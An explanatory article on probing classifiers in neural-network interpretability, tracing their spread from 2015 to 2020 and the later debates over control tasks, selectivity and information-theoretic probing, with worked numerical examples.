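# The rise and decline of probing classifiers, and what it teaches about priorities in interpretability research

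## What a probing classifier is

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the numbers a larger neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be whether a word is a noun or a verb, whether a sentence is in the past tense, or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on, the numbers inside the network carry information about that property. Probes are a tool used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

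From about 2015 to 2020, probing became one of the leading ways to study language models. Critics then argued that a probe's score may reflect the probe more than the network, and that a probe can find information the network never uses. Many researchers moved to methods that change a network's internal numbers and measure the effect on its output. Probes are still in wide use in 2026, some as monitors that check AI systems for dangerous behaviour, so whether probing has declined depends on what one counts. The history also bears on how people in a young field should choose what to work on.

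### Layers and activations

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for words, usually the next word. It first cuts the text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to produce a new vector for each word or piece. The constants in these steps are the model's weights, which training sets through a very large number of small corrections.

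The vector at a given layer and word position is called an activation or, in many papers, a representation. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, became a favourite subject of probing studies. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation, so a ten-word sentence yields at least 120 activations. Nobody assigns a meaning such as "noun" to any of the 768 numbers, so researchers need a tool to find out what an activation contains.

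Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other word positions, and another step that transforms the vector at each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, each step adds its result to the vector it receives. Information added by one layer can therefore stay in the vector through many later layers, even if no later part of the model uses it.

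### Building a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, uses f for the model under study, x for an input, f_l(x) for the activation at layer l and z for the property of interest. The probe, g, predicts z from f_l(x). In Belinkov's example, f labels the sentiment of a text and z is the part of speech of each word, so the probe predicts a property that f was not trained to output.

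The researcher first freezes f, so its weights no longer change. She runs f on a collection of sentences, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and pairs each one with its correct label, which often comes from human annotators. She trains g on part of this collection, adjusting its weights until its guesses match the labels, and then measures its accuracy on the rest. She tests on separate examples because a probe could score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing the labels. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

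Held-out data do not remove every risk. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a probe that always predicts the position of a red mug because the mug was the only target object in its training data. Test examples from the same recordings would contain the same mug, so the probe would still score well on them.

Belinkov also points out that the score depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the labelled data used to train the probe. Crediting an accuracy of 88% to the model therefore requires an assumption about the other three.

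### Linear and MLP probes

The simplest common probe is linear. Writing h for the activation f_l(x), Alain and Bengio give it as

g(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities adding up to one. With only two classes a single score is enough:

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The probe multiplies each of the activation's d coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. This divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary.

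The following example is invented, and its activations have two coordinates instead of hundreds. Suppose that training on some labelled words gives the weight vector w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The score is then the first coordinate minus the second, and a positive score means "noun". On eight held-out words the probe does this:

| Word | True class | Activation | Score | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
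| river | noun | (4, 1) | 3 | noun |
| idea | noun | (3, 2) | 1 | noun |
| table | noun | (5, 3) | 2 | noun |
| walk (in "a long walk") | noun | (2, 3) | −1 | verb |
| sing | verb | (1, 4) | −3 | verb |
| carry | verb | (1, 2) | −1 | verb |
| forget | verb | (3, 5) | −2 | verb |
| arrive | verb | (2, 5) | −3 | verb |

Seven of the eight outputs are right, an accuracy of 87.5%. Always answering "noun" would have given 50%.

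A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activation and the output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum and passes it through a non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. This lets the probe learn boundaries that bend. Suppose two nouns sat at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and two verbs at (0, 2) and (2, 0). No straight line separates the nouns from the verbs, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly. An MLP probe with two hidden units can classify all four correctly. One unit computes the first coordinate minus the second, the other computes the reverse, and each replaces negative values with zero. The two results add up to 0 for both nouns and 2 for both verbs.

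A similar pattern appeared in a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that linear probes distinguishing black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead labelled the stones "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A stone is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's, which is the same criss-cross arrangement as the four points above. So a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing, since the researcher may have picked the wrong description of it.

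The hidden layers that make MLP probes flexible also make them more able to compute the property themselves. Researchers later devised control tasks, which use random labels, to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from its own learning.

### Decodable, accessible, used

Researchers can take high accuracy to support at least three claims about a model, some much stronger than others. Belinkov found that papers switched between terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them, which made it hard to tell which claim an experiment was meant to support.

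The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the activations. A good held-out score establishes this almost by definition. This is a modest finding on its own, because a powerful enough classifier could also distinguish nouns from verbs in the raw text, which would reveal nothing about the model f.

It is a stronger claim that the model represents the property in an accessible form, one that a simple rule can read off. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and the same image as a printout of raw computer code. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help a person who had to run. They connect this to a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does:

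I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The deeper layers of an image classifier cannot hold more information about the image than the shallower ones, but they can hold it in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. On one image network, linear probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

Even an accessible property may be a minor part of what an activation contains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports on a speech model tuned to identify speakers. A probe could recover speech sounds from the model's top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but the speech sounds contributed almost nothing when the researchers tried to reconstruct the activations from known properties of the input.

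The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that how the activations encode it affects the model's output. Training a probe cannot test this claim, because g learns from saved activations and has no connection to the output of f. Belinkov writes that early work largely assumed that the model uses the property.

A small network in lecture slides by Potts, *Analysis methods in NLP*, shows how badly probing can mislead. The network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. One internal unit holds x + y and another holds z. A researcher who probed those two units would conclude that the network first adds x and y and then adds z. But a third unit computes x + y + z directly from the inputs, and the output depends only on that unit because the final weights on the other two are zero.

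In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding proposes a test for whether a model uses a property. The test is to reduce the information an activation carries about the property, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model does worse at its task. In the invented example above, the activation for "river" is (4, 1). Removing everything that lies along the probe's direction (1, −1) leaves (2.5, 2.5), and the probe's score drops from 3 to 0, so it no longer classifies "river" as a noun. If the later layers depend only on the sum of the two coordinates, which is still 5, the output stays exactly the same and the model was not using the noun–verb information. If they depend on the first coordinate instead, their input falls from 4 to 2.5 and the output can change. The probe's accuracy is 87.5% in both cases, so it can't distinguish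 them.

Harding also holds that a model represents a property only if an activation could in principle get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a later philosophical account, drops that condition but keeps similar conditions on information and use. The same gap between information and use appears in neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object.

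Most of the later dispute about probing is over whether showing that information is "decodable" also shows that it is "accessible" or "used". Few critics doubted that the probes had predicted what they were reported to predict.

### Intervention and faithfulness

The edit to "river" is an intervention. In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations during a run, by deleting part of them, adding a vector or swapping in values from another input, and compares the output with that of an unedited run. If the outputs differ, the output depends on the edited part, but Hu and colleagues stress that several explanations of what that part does may fit the same difference.

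Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation a model performs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Harding gives a hypothetical example in which an explanation could be plausible but unfaithful. A model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that outputs "verb" at that word would make the suggestion plausible, but whether the suggestion is faithful depends on what the rest of the model does with the activation the probe reads.

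### Three ways for a method to decline

A method can decline in different ways. Researchers may stop accepting its results as evidence for claims they once used it to support. Its share of papers may fall even as the number of papers using it rises, if the field grows faster. Or people who build and monitor AI systems may stop relying on it.

Probing's standing, its share of papers and its practical use seem not to have moved together. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks, but hold that probing alone does not qualify as mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for the causes of a model's behaviour inside the model. They accept a probe as a way to audit a model for sensitive information, but not as proof that the model acts on that information. The distinction may matter little for a safety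 filter that only has to flag dangerous inputs, since it can work with any information that can be decoded, whether or not the model uses it.

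## How probing spread, 2015 to 2020

### From word vectors to sentence vectors

Researchers first used probes to compare word embeddings. A word embedding is a fixed vector for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it in a large collection of text. By 2015 there were several competing ways to compute embeddings. Researchers mostly judged them by checking whether related words had similar vectors, or whether the vectors improved a larger system, such as a parser, though such an improvement revealed little about what the vectors contained.

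Belinkov suggests that the first probing studies were two 2015 papers, by Gupta and colleagues and by Köhn. Both trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties of words from their embeddings. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) used linear probes to test six embedding methods on seven languages. The properties included part of speech, case, gender, number and tense, with labels taken from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated with grammatical structure. Köhn compared each score with a lower reference point, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and an upper one, the accuracy of giving each word its own most common label. The upper one was chosen because a fixed vector for "put" can't show whether a given sentence uses it in the past or the present. The better embeddings came close to the upper reference point on every task.

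In 2016 researchers extended the method from word embeddings to whole networks. Shi and colleagues probed a neural translation system to find out how much grammar it had learned in training, since, unlike some older systems, it had none built in. Ettinger and colleagues probed sentence embeddings, single vectors that represent whole sentences, for information about meaning.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, also studied sentence embeddings but chose simpler properties: a sentence's word count, its words, and their order. They compared an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time, with an average of the word vectors. Given enough dimensions, probes on the LSTM's vectors identified the correct length band 82 to 87% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. The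 probes identified which of two words came first with up to 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Probes predicted sentence length from averaged word vectors with 45 to 65% accuracy, although averaging seems to discard the number of words. Adi and colleagues then replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy fell only slightly. Their explanation is that the average of many vectors pointing in different directions tends to have a small magnitude. If word vectors were independent random draws centred on zero, the expected squared magnitude of the average of n vectors would be proportional to 1/n, so a probe could estimate n from the magnitude even though the vectors weren't trained to record sentence length.

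Alain and Bengio proposed probes for image networks in the same year. Their probes predicted the image's class, which was also the network's task. They also used probes to find faults that a network's overall error rate did not reveal.

### Ten tasks for sentence vectors

These early studies used different tasks, data and names for the method. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tried to standardise it in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences taken from books, and applied them to three kinds of encoder, which are networks that turn a sentence into a vector. They also tried to keep probes from relying on shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no main verb in the test sentences had been a main verb in training, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that "walked" is past tense.

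The table gives the accuracy of the MLP probes on three kinds of vector. The trained and untrained networks are the same type of LSTM, and the trained one was trained to translate English into French. The last column gives an estimate of the best achievable score, which is below 100% where an automatic parser got some labels wrong or human judges disagreed with the labels.

| Task | Most common class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Estimated ceiling |
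|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
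| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| One word replaced by another? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Two clauses in reverse order? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Averaged vectors do well on tense because English sentences often give redundant cues to it. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could succeed without finding the main verb. The untrained network's scores are harder to explain. Training it to translate raised the tense score by only 0.3 points, raised no score by more than 10.1, and lowered the word-content score by 30.5. Conneau and colleagues suggested that this type of network is suited to representing sentences even before training. Training made a larger difference in a convolutional encoder,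 whose score on top-level phrases rose from 47.5% to 77.6%.

Some very high scores were also suspect. The same kind of LSTM, trained to output parse trees, scored 95.1% on whether the subject was singular or plural, above the estimated ceiling of 88.0%. Conneau and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reproduce the errors of the parser that supplied the labels.

### Edge probing and the order of BERT's layers

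In 2018 several laboratories released models that compute a new vector for a word in each sentence where it appears. The best known were the LSTM-based ELMo and the transformers GPT and BERT. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia et al., 2019) investigated what these vectors contain that fixed word embeddings lack. Its method, edge probing, gives an MLP probe the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and trains it to predict a label, here that the ice cream is the thing eaten. The probe receives nothing else from the sentence, so any information about the other words has to come through those vectors.

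They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both wrong labels and missed ones. Averaged over the tasks, probes on the larger BERT model scored 87.3, against 75.2 for those on its context-free word vectors. For ELMo, the scores were 84.4 and 75.4. Context helped most with grammar. In ELMo, it added 15.4 points for identifying phrase types but less than 5 for attributes such as whether a participant was aware of an action. Most of ELMo's gain came from nearby words, since a simple baseline that used one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the context-free vectors and the full model.

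Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used the same tasks to ask where in BERT each kind of information appears. Older language-processing systems worked in stages, first labelling parts of speech, then parsing, then working out who did what to whom. The researchers let each probe read a weighted mixture of BERT's layers,

h = γ(s₀h⁽⁰⁾ + s₁h⁽¹⁾ + … + s_L h⁽ᴸ⁾)

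where h⁽ˡ⁾ is a word's activation at layer l, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights s add up to one. The probe learns the weights during its own training. Multiplying each layer number by its weight and adding up the results gives the average layer that the probe draws on. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes that could read layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each extra layer improved the score.

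Both measures gave the order of the old pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, and finally coreference, which is whether two expressions refer to the same thing. But they pointed to different layers. In the 24-layer BERT, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to cases that a probe can guess from superficial cues. The order is an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto a city, and the label changed to an organisation only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

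The title makes a bolder claim than the paper's limitations section, which warns that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". The next year, *CxGBERT* (2020), a study of BERT's grammatical knowledge, cited the paper as establishing that BERT seems to capture the entire pipeline, without repeating that warning.

### Parse trees as distances

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", one link separates "chef" from "was", and four separate "store" from "was", even though "store" and "was" are neighbours on the page. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. For words i and j with activations h_i and h_j, their probe computes

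d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

The probe learns only the matrix B. B picks out and rescales some directions in the activations, and the formula gives the squared distance between the two words afterward. Training adjusts B so that the squared distances match the number of links between each pair of words as closely as possible, using the same B for every sentence.

Squared distances suit trees well. Suppose B places "was" at (0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0) and "store" at (1, √3). The squared distance is then 1 from "was" to "chef", 3 from "chef" to "store", and 4 from "was" to "store". The path from "was" to "store" runs through "chef", and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances along it add up to the squared distance between its ends only if the two steps meet at a right angle, as they do here.

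To recover a tree, the researchers linked all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as short as possible, then measured the share of correct links, ignoring their direction. The best layer of the larger BERT model scored 82.5%, and ELMo scored 77.0%. A baseline that linked each word to the next scored 48.9%. Scores stopped improving once B kept 64 to 128 dimensions, out of up to 1,024.

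This was stronger evidence than an ordinary accuracy score because the probe was limited to one simple hypothesis about how the model encodes trees. But it did not show that BERT uses the trees. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt wrote that such a study can show whether a particular probe can extract something from a model, but not whether the model has learned it. It was also unclear whether the probe had found only syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, a later study, tested syntactic probes on grammatical sentences made of invented words. With one of the two probes, the average share of correct links across models fell by 15.4 points, which suggests that the probe had relied partly on the meanings of familiar words.

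### Transferability, and what a low score means

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on every layer of six models for seventeen tasks to find which activations were most widely useful. On the tasks with comparable results from earlier specialised systems, probes on the larger BERT model averaged 85.1, against 83.4 for the best of those systems that did not use pretrained models and 59.9 for probes on fixed word embeddings. The first layer worked best across tasks in the LSTM-based models, while the best layer in transformers varied by task and was usually near the middle.

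They also compared predicting neighbouring words with eleven other ways of training a network on the same text. Predicting words gave the best average, 66.5, but the next best was 66.1. Training on far more text raised the average to 79.1, so the amount of data mattered much more than the choice of task.

Liu and colleagues' most useful result for interpreting probes came from tasks on which linear probes did poorly. On detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe on ELMo scored 29.4 and an MLP probe 47.5. A probe with its own small LSTM, which could use the activations of neighbouring words, did little better than the MLP probe. They concluded that the information was in the activations but a linear rule could not extract it. On a task about phrases several levels up the parse tree, the linear probe scored 67.5, the MLP probe 78.8 and the LSTM probe 85.0. Using the context helped further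 on this task, so they concluded that ELMo had not encoded what the task needed.

Other researchers had drawn simpler conclusions. Conneau and colleagues wrote that if a tense probe succeeds, the encoder "is storing readable tense information". Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property, "this property is not encoded in the representation", though they added in brackets that it might be encoded in a way that isn't useful. Belinkov also quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who called probes "diagnostic classifiers" and took low accuracy to suggest that the information was absent. Liu's error-detection result is a counterexample to that inference, as is the Othello model whose board a linear probe could read only after researchers changed the labels.

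### Why the method spread

The best-documented reason for the spread of probing is that successful new models were opaque. Adi et al. and Conneau et al. both gave this as their motive. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) recounts that BERT's success quickly led many researchers to investigate what information it contained and how that information was spread over its layers. By 2020 this work was called "BERTology".

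Probing also had practical advantages. Conneau and colleagues pointed out that a probe works on any network that produces a vector, while many other techniques depended on a particular network's design. Köhn chose tasks with "easily obtainable data". Tenney and colleagues stressed that edge probing could use existing annotated datasets, and OntoNotes alone supplied labels for five of their eight kinds of task. Linguists had spent decades producing such annotations, so a researcher with a new model could begin at once. Conneau, Tenney, Liu, Hewitt and their co-authors all released code or data, and the study of BERT's layers reused the edge-probing tasks within months.

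Probing probably also spread because it takes little compute, but this is conjecture. Researchers only have to run the data through the large model once and train a small classifier, without training the large model. They may also have liked getting a score for every layer, which is easy to chart and makes models easy to compare. Another possible reason is that probing studies rarely failed to find a reportable result. A probe can predict sentence length even from averaged word vectors, so almost any reasonable property will give a score above chance.

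Workshops supported probing research, though it is hard to say whether they caused its growth or followed it. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language, began in 2018. A summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University that year, supported by gifts from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mitsubishi Electric, produced both the edge-probing paper and *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019). New conference tracks on interpretability may also have supported probing research, but this is a guess.

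### Probing networks that had learned nothing

The clearest early warning came from Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They mainly compared ways of training an LSTM, and they included an LSTM with random weights as a baseline. They trained MLP probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 "supertags", which describe in detail how a word combines with its neighbours, then repeated the experiment with less training data for the probes. The table shows accuracy at the best layer. The simple baseline gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

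| Task | Probe's training data | Simple baseline | Untrained LSTM | LSTM language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the trained model beat the simple baseline on parts of speech by 7.0 points, and the random network beat the same baseline by 3.9. More than half of the improvement therefore required no learning by the network. For supertags, the share was nearly two thirds. A researcher who saw only the 93.8% could easily have concluded that the network had learned grammar.

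Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network mixes neighbouring words into each activation in a way a probe can untangle, and that with enough labelled examples the probe could memorise which groups of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the words a few positions away, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks were better at grammar even though they preserved less of the exact wording, and Zhang and Bowman took this as evidence that training had taught those networks some syntax. The results with 1% of the data support their view, since the random network fell below the simple baseline while the language model lost only about 2 points on parts of speech.

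Other studies found that randomising weights had effects of different sizes. Tenney and colleagues randomised ELMo's weights above its word vectors and found that the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the improvement from context. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered 59.8% of syntactic links from a random network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 77.0% from the trained ELMo. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and found that the first LSTM layer of a fully untrained ELMo averaged 39.3, compared with 60.6 for fixed word embeddings. Simpler probes may have been less able to exploit random features, but the tasks also differed.

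Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's score on a trained model comes from the probe's own learning. A random baseline doesn't measure this, because it shows only how much a probe can achieve without a trained model.

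## Does the probe read the model or learn the task itself?

### One random label per word

Suppose someone assigns a random part of speech to each word in a list of English words. No language model was trained on these assignments, so a model's activations can't encode them. A probe that predicts them from the activations must have memorised them during its own training. Hewitt and Liang based their control tasks on this idea.

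They built one for part-of-speech tagging, using the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank for English. For each distinct word they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely to come up than rare ones, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "walk" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb both in "a long walk" and in "they walk home". They then trained two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the true tags and one to predict the random ones. Both chose from the same 45 outputs. The gap between their scores is the selectivity:

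selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

No probe can reach 100% accuracy on the control task, because some words in the test sentences never occur in the training sentences, so the probe can only guess their labels.

The table gives results for ELMo's first layer. The last two rows are probes that Hewitt and Liang restricted in order to raise selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
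|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The resulting MLP probe has about a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear one, and can evidently use them to memorise words. It could therefore have reached 97.3% on the real tags by memorising words too, but these results don't show whether it did.

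The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often mistook singular names ending in -s for plurals, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe picked up separate signs that a word was a name and that it was plural, then combined them itself. If so, the error is due more to the probe than to ELMo.

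They tried several ways of limiting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well, as the last row shows, and so did weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training on fewer sentences, as Zhang and Bowman had done, also helped with parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did little for the MLP probes on parts of speech. With dropout, the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Early stopping also had little effect on that task. The methods that worked did so only within a narrow range of settings.

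The results were less clear for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. In the control task, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which compares two activations using a single table of weights, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A one-layer MLP probe scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was slightly negative. No restriction made the bilinear probe as accurate as the best MLP probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a less selective probe may sometimes be the right choice.

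### Selectivity reverses the order of ELMo's layers

Earlier studies found that part-of-speech probes did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors. The control column can be calculated from the other two.

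| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer scores 0.6 points lower on accuracy than a probe on the first layer, but 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually guess the tag. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, which makes the word easier to identify. A probe on the second layer can rely less on the word's identity, so more of its accuracy may come from grammatical information that ELMo computed from context.

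With an MLP probe, the second layer had a selectivity of 8.8, against 1.6 for the untrained network. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 97.0% and 97.1%, so on accuracy alone the layer seems to have gained nothing from training.

Hewitt and Liang offered this as an alternative hypothesis and left open which layer is better. Their caution was sensible, because the second layer's advantage comes entirely from its lower score on the random tags. A layer that kept less information about which word it was processing would also gain selectivity, as long as its score on the real tags fell less. The advantage also depended on the task, since the bilinear probe's selectivity for dependency edges was about the same on both layers (6.7 and 6.2).

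### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that limiting the probe was a mistake. They began by asking what a probe is supposed to measure, and answered that it should measure mutual information, the amount by which seeing an activation R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

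H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before anyone sees the activation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, because that would require knowing the true probability of every tag given every activation. A probe supplies an estimate. The estimate is its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag:

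cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. A probe can therefore only overestimate the remaining uncertainty and so underestimate the information. The best available probe gives the closest estimate, and restricting it makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and an activation encoding the answer.

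The same definition leads to an awkward result. The data-processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio had applied to a network's layers, also covers the step from a sentence to its activations. If S is a sentence and BERT(S) the full set of activations that BERT computes from it, then

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Anything that the activations reveal about a tag is also available to someone who has only the sentence, since that person could run BERT on it. Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is reasonable if one ignores rounding. Then someone with the activations could in principle work back to the sentence, so BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that never gave two sentences the same activations. A perfect probe would therefore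 measure a property of English, namely how far its sentences determine their tags.

They did think probing needed a baseline, and proposed control functions. A control task leaves the activations alone and randomises the labels. A control function keeps the true labels and removes something from the activations. Theirs replaced each activation with a fixed embedding of the same word, taken from a collection called fastText, which removed the effect of context. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

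gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where c is the control function. They estimated it for multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages, in eleven languages, training 50 MLP probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech started at 3.61 bits and fell to 0.39 with the fastText vector and to 0.23 with BERT's activation. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the starting uncertainty. The largest gain was 8.8%, in Korean, and only five of the eleven languages had a positive one. For the labels on dependency links, all eleven gains were positive but ranged only from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a model has learned about syntax, because the word alone nearly settles the answer.

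The true gains can't be negative, because an activation determines which word it belongs to and so must carry at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. Yet the estimate for Turkish was −4.2%. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that their probes had too little data to find everything in BERT's activations. This weakens the argument for treating probing as a measure of mutual information, since even their carefully tuned probes produced estimates with the wrong sign.

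They also objected to control tasks directly. The best way to solve a control task is with a lookup table that stores the label of every word in the training data and guesses the most common label for any other word. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although people learn a language partly by memorising words. They were also unpersuaded by the example of the misread names ending in -s. More complex probes made fewer errors overall, so they thought a misleading probe should be replaced with a better one.

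Pimentel and colleagues accepted that many researchers who used simple probes cared about how easily a probe could extract a property, and that mutual information ignores this. They knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction and urged others to try. Some later work adopted their mutual information criterion. For example, *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), which looks for the individual neurons that carry a property, treats the probe with the highest estimate of mutual information as the best.

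### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring ease by how far a probe can compress the labels. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. That is 2 bits when p is 1/4, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and close to zero when p is close to 1. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate it to him.

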